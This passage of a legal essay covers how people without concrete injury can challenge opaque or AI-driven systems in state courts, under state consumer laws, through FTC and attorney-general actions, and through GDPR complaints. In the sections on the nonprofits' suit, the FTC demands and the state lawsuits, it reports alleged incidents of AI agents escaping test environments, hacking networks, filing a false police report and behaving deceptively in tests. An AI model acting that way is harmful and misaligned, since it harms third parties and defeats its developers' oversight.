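That took a leak that the government has charged as a crime, though, and a leak does not always lead to a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, used Snowden's documents to challenge a different kind of surveillance, and the Fourth Circuit agreed in 2017 that it had standing. In 2021 the same court ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

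Discovery is a weaker safeguard than leaks, since a plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before she can get it. Vargas got past that stage because she had sat next to a friend and could compare what each of them was shown. Facebook's records might have shown whether Opiotennione would have received the adverts, but her case was dismissed before she could request those records.

People investigate large, visible disasters, so secrets about them come out more readily than secrets about small losses, but they may still come out too late. In April 2026 the law firm Edelson filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI for clients affected by a shooting that killed a teacher's aide and several children (Edelson, 2026). The complaints allege that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged the attacker's account months earlier for planning gun violence, and that a safety team had judged the threat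 credible. If that is true, OpenAI had the information while it could still have been useful. The families have standing now because their relatives were killed or injured.

The deadline to sue may pass before anyone notices a small loss. A consumer must sue under the FCRA within two years of discovering a violation, and no more than five years after it happened. If a hiring program wrongly marked down an applicant in January 2026, she would lose her claim in January 2031, even if she first heard of the program in February 2031.

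## State courts as an alternative route

A plaintiff who cannot show a concrete injury cannot pursue an FCRA claim in federal court but may be able to in state court, whereas a missed deadline bars the claim in both. Each state decides who may sue in its courts. Some have adopted the federal rule, while others let people sue over a violation that caused them no concrete harm, even when the law is federal.

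### Why Article III does not bind state courts

The leading case concerned mining leases. Congress had given Arizona land to support its schools, on the condition that the state charge what the land was worth. Taxpayers and a teachers' association sued in Arizona state court, arguing that the state's flat royalty on minerals broke that condition. They won in the state supreme court, and the mining companies took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

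In *ASARCO Inc. v. Kadish* (1989), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a federal judge would have had to dismiss the suit at the start, because nobody could tell whether higher royalties would lower taxes or raise pay for the taxpayers and teachers who sued. But Article III does not restrict state courts, "even when they address issues of federal law", so Arizona's judges had been free to decide the case.

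The U.S. Supreme Court could review the Arizona ruling because the ruling had injured the mining companies by putting their leases in doubt. If the taxpayers had lost, they could not have sought the Court's review, because they had no injury. The rule therefore favours defendants on appeal, since a company that loses a no-injury case in a state court can ask the justices to correct the state court's reading of federal law and a losing consumer cannot.

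The FCRA allows consumers to sue in a federal court or in "any other court of competent jurisdiction". A dismissal for lack of standing leaves the merits undecided, so a plaintiff can sue again in a state court if the filing deadline has not passed. Justice Thomas predicted in his *TransUnion* dissent that consumers would do so.

### Removal and remand

Defendants can often influence which court hears a case. Suppose a rejected applicant sues a hiring-software vendor in state court, claiming that the vendor ignored her rights under the FCRA.

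1. Within 30 days of receiving the complaint, the vendor can file a notice that moves the case to federal court. This is called removal, and it needs no judge's permission. The vendor may do it because the claim rests on a federal statute. It could also remove most large class actions under state law, if they involve at least 100 people and more than $5 million, and at least one class member comes from a different state than a defendant.
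2. The applicant can ask the federal judge to send the case back. If she doesn't, the judge must still check that she has standing.
3. The vendor chose federal court, so it has to show that she has a concrete injury.
4. If it fails, the judge must return the case to the state court. This is called remand, and it can happen at any time before final judgment.
5. The state court then applies its own rule on standing.

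Because of the third step, the company has to argue that it may have hurt the plaintiff, a role reversal that Hua noted. Eightfold took on this burden when it removed Kistler's case to federal court.

Two customers sued SP Plus, a company that runs car parks, in an Illinois court because their receipts showed the expiry dates of their bank cards. SP Plus moved the case to federal court, then asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that nobody had been harmed. The judge agreed, but in *Collier v. SP Plus Corp.* (2018), the Seventh Circuit called this strategy dubious and ordered the case back to the state court.

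A company that believes nobody was hurt therefore gains little from removal except delay, and it may have to pay the plaintiff's costs of getting the case returned to state court. Removal can also fail for reasons unrelated to injury. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dispute over some 100,000 visits that Anthropic's bots allegedly made to Reddit. Reddit relied on its user agreement, while Anthropic argued that federal copyright law governed the claims.

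### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 shows how broadly a state can allow lawsuits. It requires a company to tell people in writing and get their written consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans. "Any person aggrieved" by a violation may sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

In 2014 Alexander Rosenbach, aged 14, visited a Six Flags amusement park on a school trip and picked up a season pass that his mother had bought online. The park scanned his thumb. His mother sued, saying that nobody had told the family about the scan beforehand or asked for consent. She did not claim that anyone had stolen or misused the print.

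In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court held that Alexander was "aggrieved" because the park had violated his legal right, and that he did not need to show further harm. The court reasoned that following the law costs a business little, while a person whose fingerprint leaks can never replace it. If people had to wait for a leak before suing, the law could not prevent one.

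In 2023 the same court held that the hamburger chain White Castle had violated the Act each time an employee scanned a finger, and the company estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. State legislators amended the Act in 2024 to allow one recovery per person. With one recovery each, the same workers could claim between $9.5 million and $47.5 million in total. Justice Kavanaugh feared this kind of liability when he imagined a clean-air law that paid every citizen $100. Illinois dealt with it by limiting the damages while still allowing people to sue.

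### Pleading around federal court

Once plaintiffs knew that Illinois courts required no harm beyond a violation of the biometric law, some tried to keep their cases there. In 2020 Melissa Thornley sued Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in a Chicago state court under several parts of the law. Clearview moved the case to federal court, and she dropped it.

Thornley then filed a narrower suit with two other plaintiffs. They relied only on a provision that forbids companies to sell or profit from biometric data, and defined their class as people who had suffered no injury except the violation itself. Clearview removed this case to federal court too. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI, Inc.* (2021), Judge Diane Wood of the Seventh Circuit sent it back to state court because the plaintiffs had not alleged a concrete injury, though someone else might suffer one when a company sells her face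 scan. She recognized that the plaintiffs had written their complaint to stay out of federal court, and held that they were generally entitled to do so.

The tactic has two drawbacks. The narrower complaint left out the claim that Clearview had scanned people without consent, a kind of violation the Seventh Circuit had treated as a concrete injury in a 2020 case about vending machines. A class defined as unharmed also excludes anyone who was harmed, and those people have the most to claim.

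The ACLU and several other groups, including some that represent survivors of domestic violence, brought another case against Clearview in 2020, which stayed in the Illinois courts. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to give most private businesses in the United States access to its database. The people the settlement protects did not have to prove that Clearview had searched for them. EPIC's members had been in much the same position when a federal judge dismissed their case over the Postal Service's use of the software.

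### A receipt in a plastic bag

Illinois courts were less open to FCRA suits. In March 2019, Calley Fausett added money to a prepaid debit card at a Walgreens store in Phoenix. Her receipts showed the card's first six and last four digits, although a 2003 amendment to the FCRA forbids stores to print more than the last five. She sued in Illinois, where Walgreens has its headquarters, and the trial judge let her represent everyone who had received such a receipt, at least 1,596,850 people. At $100 to $1,000 each, Walgreens faced liability of roughly $160 million to $1.6 billion.

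In *Fausett v. Walgreen Co*, the Illinois Appellate Court held that a wilful violation of the plaintiff's rights was enough for standing. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed that decision on November 20, 2025, with six justices agreeing and the seventh taking no part. Justice Lisa Holder White confirmed that state courts apply their own standing rules even to claims under federal statutes, but she distinguished two kinds of standing. If a legislature has specified who may sue, as it does with the words "any person aggrieved", a plaintiff only has to fit that description. Otherwise, the plaintiff needs an injury that is "distinct and palpable".

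Holder White found that Congress had not specified who may sue under the FCRA, so Fausett had to show an injury, and she could not. She had kept the receipt at home, and the first six digits of the card number identified only the bank. At most she faced a higher risk of identity theft. Earlier in 2025, in a case about a data breach at a medical clinic, the court had held that a risk cannot support a claim for damages, which is also the rule in *TransUnion*.

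The opinion is weakest in its reading of the FCRA. A company that wilfully breaks the Act "is liable to that consumer", and it is hard to see who else Congress could have expected to sue. The ruling also leaves *Rosenbach* less secure than it looks, because the Illinois Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether even people whom a statute entitles to sue must show a concrete injury.

Illinois still differs from federal law in treating a lack of standing as a defence, which the defendant has to raise and prove. Walgreens did this by questioning Fausett under oath. A company that secretly scored a job applicant might find it harder, because the proof that the score did no damage would probably be in the company's own records, which the applicant could ask to see.

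In *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Fausett v. Walgreen Co*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had warned of "ruinous litigation" by customers who lost nothing, while Public Citizen filed a brief supporting Fausett. In *Most consequential civil decision of 21st Century issued by Illinois Supreme Court*, defence lawyers Eckler and Sack (2025) wrote that no court in Illinois can now hear such claims. That is right for FCRA claims without harm, but their title overstates the decision, which did not affect suits under the biometric law.

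### California's divided courts

Many of the largest AI developers are headquartered in California, so its rules may matter more than those of Illinois. California's appeals courts disagree about the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA).

Ernesto Limon alleged that Circle K, a convenience store chain, had used a defective form to get his permission for a background check. After his case failed in federal court, he sued in California state court, where the trial judge dismissed the case on similar grounds, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores Inc.* (2022), the Fifth District Court of Appeal agreed, holding that missing information with no adverse effect does not give a person standing under California law. EPIC (2023) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the court had borrowed the federal rule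 instead of applying California's more generous one.

The California Supreme Court declined to hear *Limon* in January 2023. Law360's *Calif. FCRA Ruling Boosts Technical Claim Defense* (2023) reports that it also refused requests to withdraw the opinion from publication, so the opinion remained a precedent. Another appeal court followed it in a suit against Experian over a missing notice. The consumers had shown no "downstream consequences", a test federal judges had taken from *TransUnion*. In Public Justice's *Muha v. Experian* (2025), the consumers' lawyers asked the California Supreme Court to reject that test.

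Terry Askins had a complaint much like Limon's. He applied online to CRST, a trucking company, which ran background checks on him before and after hiring him. He said its forms did not meet the FCRA's requirements. The trial judge approved a class action but withdrew approval after *Limon* because Askins had shown only that the forms confused him. In June 2026, the First District of the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc.*

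Fliegel and Simons explain that in California, whether a person can sue under a statute depends mainly on what the statute requires. Until 1996, consumers could recover only their actual damages for a wilful violation. Congress then added the alternative of $100 to $1,000, and the California court concluded that this option would serve little purpose if consumers still had to prove a loss. The Illinois justices, who had read the same section seven months earlier, looked instead for a phrase naming the people who may sue.

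| Where a consumer sues over an FCRA breach that caused no further harm | Can she claim statutory damages? |
|---|---|
| Any federal court | No (*TransUnion*) |
| Illinois state court | No (*Fausett*) |
| California's Fifth District, which includes Fresno | No (*Limon*) |
| California's First District, which includes San Francisco | Yes (*Askins*) |

The California Supreme Court does not appear to have agreed to review *Askins*. Until it settles the question, a trial judge elsewhere in the state can choose which decision to follow, though most follow their own district. Kistler and her fellow plaintiff sued Eightfold in Contra Costa County, which is in the First District. If the federal judge finds they lack standing, their case will return to one of the few places where they don't need a concrete injury.

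### The president's power as an objection

Walgreens also made a broader argument that would have barred Fausett from suing in any state court. Article II of the Constitution gives the president the job of enforcing federal law. In *TransUnion*, Kavanaugh wrote that letting unharmed people sue would violate Article III and also "infringe on the Executive Branch's Article II authority". Walgreens reasoned that if Congress has no power to let unharmed consumers enforce federal law, it cannot let them do so in state court either, because the limits on Congress are the same in every court.

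Phillips complains that *TransUnion* merely sends plaintiffs to state court. One response is that if the majority was serious about protecting the executive, a state court that hears the same claim harms the executive just as much.

The Illinois Appellate Court replied that *TransUnion* concerned Article III and that Kavanaugh's remark about the president did not create a separate rule. The Illinois Supreme Court did not need to discuss the point, since Fausett lost anyway. *ASARCO* supports the appellate court's answer, because the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in that case that state courts may hear federal claims from people without federal standing, and the *TransUnion* majority did not overrule it. Suing for money that the law says a company owes the plaintiff also differs from enforcing the law for the public, as Fausett could not have fined Walgreens or decided which other shops to pursue.

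Her class action came closer to public enforcement because it covered 1.6 million people, with possible liability in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court could still adopt Walgreens's argument in another case, but that would bar only claims under federal statutes. The president does not enforce Illinois's biometric law, so under that argument he has no reason to object when Illinois lets private people enforce it.

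### Lost money or property

State rules can also be stricter than Article III. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and a plaintiff can use it to challenge a breach of almost any other law. Anyone could once sue under it, and some lawyers exploited this by demanding settlements from small businesses, such as car repair shops, over trivial violations. In 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice.

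The California Supreme Court has interpreted the requirement of lost money fairly generously for shoppers. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought working locks that were falsely labeled as made in the United States. The court held that the buyers had lost money because they would not have bought the locks without the label.

People judged by an AI system have usually bought nothing from the company that runs it. If a landlord reads a false criminal record about a tenant, the damage to her reputation is concrete enough for a federal court, but that damage alone is not a loss of money or property. A rejected job applicant would probably struggle to show such a loss too, since she had no right to the wages of a job she never got. The Unfair Competition Law is therefore a worse option than federal court for these plaintiffs.

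Organisations may be better placed than individuals to sue in state court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients to specialists outside its network. The association's staff had spent at least 200 hours advising doctors about the policy, and the California Supreme Court held that this time counted as a loss of money or property. The court required that the group's mission be genuine and predate the dispute, and that the costs be separate from those of the lawsuit. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from medical associations opposed to mifepristone.

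### Four nonprofits against frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups used this law to ask a judge in San Francisco to halt the development of more capable AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two belonging to SpaceX.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident at OpenAI that July, in which hundreds of AI agents allegedly left their test environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The plaintiffs allege that developers then investigated thousands of similar events, including one in which an AI system sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another in which an agent got into an Australian government healthcare database.

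The plaintiffs call the companies' systems "black boxes" that even their makers do not fully understand, and rely heavily on the executives' statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The plaintiffs also quote a filing from that same week, made before Anthropic sold shares to the public, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

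According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches human intelligence across the board, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that hack other people's computers
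- releasing models that can slip out of their developers' control

The nonprofits also argue that the conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. In California, a private plaintiff who sues directly over a public nuisance must usually show that it harmed her differently from the general public. The nonprofits have sued under the Unfair Competition Law instead, which presumably lets them rely on nuisance without meeting that requirement.

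EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two orders the groups want. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of filing. The second would bar them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. The groups are not asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not provide.

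To meet the lost-money rule, the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This argument closely follows the *Aetna* decision. It should be easiest to make for a group that normally works on something other than AI and can name a project it gave up. The Alliance for Secure AI may have more trouble, because an organisation founded to warn about AI was presumably going to spend its money on AI work anyway. The companies are also likely to reply that the doctors' association answered questions about a policy already in force, while much of this complaint concerns systems that do not yet exist.

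Standing is still a smaller obstacle here than it was for the lawyer Hunt. A federal judge dismissed his similar suit against OpenAI because the harms he feared were speculative, but these groups can rely on money they have already spent. The companies would also have difficulty moving the case to federal court. A defendant generally cannot remove a case based only on state law from the courts of its home state, and most of the companies have their headquarters in California. If they found a federal issue, they would then have to show that the nonprofits have standing under Article III. The mifepristone decision suggests that the nonprofits do not, so the federal court would probably send the case back to state court.

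Winning on the merits looks much harder. The hacking incidents have allegedly happened, and existing law forbids breaking into computers, but they would most naturally support an order against releasing systems that hack, which is much narrower than a freeze on all progress. No statute clearly prohibits building superintelligence, so the broadest request depends on persuading a judge that the work is a nuisance. California judges may also decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy questions that they think belong to legislators or regulators. A separate lawsuit complicates the companies' position by accusing some of them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

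Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The article also reports that Florida and a group of eight other states have sued OpenAI. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response to the nonprofits' suit and no judge had ruled on it. No judge appears to have ruled since.

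The groups could learn a lot without winning. California plaintiffs can usually demand documents within weeks of serving a complaint, and a motion to dismiss does not automatically suspend that right. The companies would object that their safety tests and training methods are trade secrets, but a judge would at least have to consider the request, a stage Hunt's first complaint never reached.

### Arbitration clauses and a federal override

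Arbitration clauses block lawsuits in state court as firmly as in federal court. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Federal Arbitration Act applies in state courts, and in 2011 it overturned a California rule that protected consumers' right to bring class actions. A chatbot user who accepted an arbitration clause will usually have to arbitrate her claim alone.

Article III does not bind arbitrators either, so an arbitrator could award a consumer statutory damages even if she had no concrete injury. But the hearing would be private, and the decision would set no precedent. In California, under *McGill v. Citibank, N.A.* (2017), a contract cannot take away a consumer's right to seek an order that protects the general public, though she must still meet the lost-money rule if she sues under the Unfair Competition Law. People who never agreed to arbitrate, such as those whose photographs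 Clearview copied, can still go to court.

Congress could narrow the route further by overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. By mid-November 2026 Congress had not regulated AI, although ABC News reported that this might change after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

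The effect of an override would depend on its wording. If it cancelled only laws written specifically for AI, it would remove state duties to test or disclose hiring software but leave the Unfair Competition Law and the law of nuisance in place. An override would not affect FCRA claims in state courts, because the FCRA is a federal law. But Congress could keep claims under a federal statute out of state courts by giving federal courts sole authority to hear them, as it has for copyright. If it passed a national AI disclosure law on those terms, people with no concrete injury could not enforce it in any court.

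## Review that needs no injured plaintiff

Officials could still enforce such a law. The federal government can sue a company for breaking a federal statute without showing that the breach hurt anyone else. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court treated a violation of the government's laws as an injury to its sovereignty, which gives the government its own stake in the suit. States have the same interest in their own laws, and they usually sue in their own courts, where Article III does not apply.

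This advantage applies only to a government's own law. A state suing over a federal agency's action needs an ordinary injury, such as the lost funding that let several states challenge the census question.

Harm can still matter in a government's case, because legislatures often make it part of the offence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it involves a misleading claim or omission that would matter to a consumer's decision, even if nobody has lost anything. The FTC can therefore sue a vendor that falsely advertises that it has tested its hiring software, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. If the vendor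 doesn't test the software and makes no claim about testing, the FTC will probably have to show that the software is likely to hurt people.

### Evidence before a lawsuit

A private plaintiff usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before she can see the defendant's files, but officials can see them before anyone has filed a case. The FTC, for example, uses civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court compared the agency to a grand jury, which does not need a "case or controversy" to gather evidence and can investigate on suspicion, or even "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

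This suits hidden systems well, because an investigator can demand a company's files, such as error logs, test results and internal messages, to find out whether anything is wrong. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand, but courts generally do so if the material is relevant and the burden is reasonable.

State attorneys general have similar powers. By June 2026 a group of them was demanding internal documents from OpenAI on subjects such as how it handles consumer data, as Miller (2026) reports in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*. The company was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

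### Rite Aid's cameras

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores. The software compared shoppers with pictures of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and alerted employees when it found a match. Employees then followed customers, searched them or called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In one five-day period, the system sent more than 900 alerts for the same picture, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle.

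The FTC sued in December 2023, calling the practice unfair. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had not tracked false alerts, and had told employees not to reveal the system to customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled immediately. It paid no fine, but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security and agreed to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them.

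The girl had an injury that any court would recognise, but most of the shoppers the cameras scanned did not, and many never knew about the cameras. The FTC could challenge the lack of testing without separating shoppers who had such an injury from those who didn't, as a class action would have had to do.

But the case came more than three years after Rite Aid had switched the system off following a Reuters investigation. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban.

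Officials have also enforced FCRA duties that private plaintiffs struggle to enforce. In October 2023 the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused TransUnion's tenant-screening business of reporting inaccurate eviction records and hiding the names of the vendors that supplied them. TransUnion paid $15 million. Unlike Kelly and Bey, who sued RealPage, the agencies did not have to show which renters would have used a vendor's name.

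### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*). Several of the companies' unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests. The investigation had begun that summer (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

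Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe* (Curi, 2026), the agency said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and had warned them that the investigation could be costly and force changes to its models.

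The FTC does not appear to have sued either company since. If it does, it will have to show either a misleading statement about safety or a likely injury to consumers, because the agency polices trade. That requirement may limit what it can do about a dangerous test that never reached the public. Even without suing, it can read records about the incidents that no private plaintiff has a right to see.

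### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it encouraged suicide and violence and collected children's data without parental consent. It relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and adds claims for negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance.

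The attorney general explains in one paragraph why he may sue. The Act authorises his office to enforce it in the public interest, and he has determined that this case serves that interest. For each wilful violation, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000, payable to the state. "Wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The complaint alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in Florida are under 13. If a court found 20,000 such users and counted one violation for each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, and the state would not have to show that any child had lost anything. The negligence and design claims are more demanding because they require proof of damage.

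OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The complaint cites a federal children's privacy law, but only as a standard for what counts as unfair under Florida law. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that Cannon sent the case back in September because this use of the federal law did not give her jurisdiction.

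On September 28 Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction requiring OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and keep minors off the chatbot. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the motion's argument that AI executives have called for limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

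The first of these requests resembles what Tamlyn Hunt wanted from a federal judge in Hawaii. The judge dismissed his complaint partly because AI threatened him no more than anyone else in the state. That objection does not apply to an attorney general, who sues on behalf of everyone in the state. But a deceptive-trade law fits an order against misleading claims much better than an order against building models, and Florida still has to persuade a judge that the law allows the latter.

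### Other states follow

In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman about an experimental model that had broken into several computer networks. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the group, they demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their complaints share long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about rogue agents, and Iowa added a count about how the company tests its agents. That count comes closest to a direct challenge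 to an opaque AI process, because the tests were internal and most Iowans had no contact with the tests.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and wants rules for the whole industry (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Texas sued the company and Altman later that month (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had developed AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

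The table includes details of the remedies from Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

| Action in 2026 | Legal basis | What officials want | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices | Documents and testimony | No lawsuit announced |
| Florida's suit | State consumer protection law, negligence, product liability, fraud, nuisance | Penalties, damages, and limits on marketing, data collection and new models | Back in state court, with no reported ruling on the injunction |
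| Eight states' suits | State consumer protection laws, and in some cases privacy law | Penalties, damages, changes to ChatGPT and, in some suits, limits on self-improving models | Pending, with no reported ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law |

### What officials leave undone

The FTC covers consumer protection and competition across most of the American economy. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. An agency of that size can't examine every hiring tool and tenant score, so it tends to focus on large companies and scandals that are already public.

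States can add capacity by hiring private lawyers. Florida's complaint lists attorneys from Keller Postman, and the eight states share the same counsel. The states may be seeking money as well as responding to harm, since they sued soon after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

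Politics can also affect whom officials pursue. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025, and Ferguson now co-chairs the president's AI task force. In December 2025 the commission cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews, and cited the president's AI policy as a reason. Anthropic told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony from the company's executives appears to confirm this. That is hard to judge because the FTC will not say who else has received a similar demand.

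Courts can stop an investigation that punishes a critic. In August 2025, Judge Sooknanan blocked an FTC demand to the watchdog group Media Matters because she found it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. But courts seldom make an agency start an investigation. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

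Even a successful investigation may reveal little to the public. Documents that the FTC obtains through a civil investigative demand are exempt from FOIA requests, and a settlement avoids a trial where they might become public. The complaint against Rite Aid revealed a great deal, but the order required the company to delete the algorithms, so outside researchers will never test them. The FTC also sent OpenAI a demand in July 2023, asking among other things about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, but the agency appears never to have announced a result.

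### The case for leaving it to officials

In *TransUnion*, Kavanaugh argued that someone accountable to the public should decide which breaches to pursue. Every large company breaks some rule, and an official can ignore trivial breaches, give a firm time to fix a mistake, or weigh a product's benefits against its faults. A class-action lawyer has a financial reason to pursue whatever breach covers the most people. When nobody exercises an official's judgment, a company can face a threat like the $17 billion in damages White Castle faced over finger scans. An official can also ask for a remedy that helps everyone, such as testing, instead of a cheque for each class member.

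Having many enforcers reduces the risk from any one being biased or idle. Most state attorneys general are elected, and they answer to different voters. Seven of the eight who sued on October 14 are Republicans, but California's is a Democrat.

The argument is weakest for breaches nobody can see. Voters can punish an attorney general for ignoring a notorious chatbot, but not for ignoring an untested benefits formula that neither they nor their newspapers know about. They also usually don't learn when an agency has looked at a system and quietly dropped the matter. Accountability to voters therefore depends on some of the same information that private plaintiffs lack.

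### Complaints without harm in Europe

European law lets individuals prompt an official investigation without proving harm. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can complain to a national data protection authority if they think an organization is processing their personal data unlawfully. The authority can then order the organization to hand over information, enter its premises and examine its equipment.

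Under the GDPR, a complaint must concern the complainant's own data. This resembles the American requirement that an injury be personal to the plaintiff, but the GDPR does not also require the injury to be concrete. Justice Thomas would have adopted a similar rule. The GDPR's rule still excludes people who object to an AI system that has never processed data about them.

The authority must investigate to an appropriate extent, and the complainant can go to court if it ignores the complaint. The EU Court of Justice, which gives binding interpretations of EU law, held in December 2023 that courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. It ruled in September 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a fine or another sanction. European regulators therefore also have some discretion, but unlike the FDA in *Heckler*, they have to explain how they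 used it.

The GDPR also lets people ask any company whether it holds data about them and get a copy, usually within a month. Someone who suspects that a hiring platform has scored her can write to it, but only if she knows its name. Many of Eightfold's alleged subjects did not know the company's name.

### The politics of an Austrian letterbox

The rules for compensation are different. From 2017, Austria's postal service, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data, so that parties could target their adverts. The postal service inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. It never shared this, but when he found out he felt insulted and exposed, and he claimed €1,000.

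In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a claimant seeking compensation for a GDPR breach must prove damage and that the breach caused it. But the court rejected an Austrian rule that distress must reach a certain level of seriousness before it can be compensated. National courts decide how much to award, which may be very little.

In the United States, this man would have been in much the same position as the 6,332 people whose false terrorist alerts stayed inside TransUnion, except that he knew about his label and was upset by it. The Supreme Court left open whether such distress would be enough to bring a lawsuit, but European law allows the claim if he can prove the distress.

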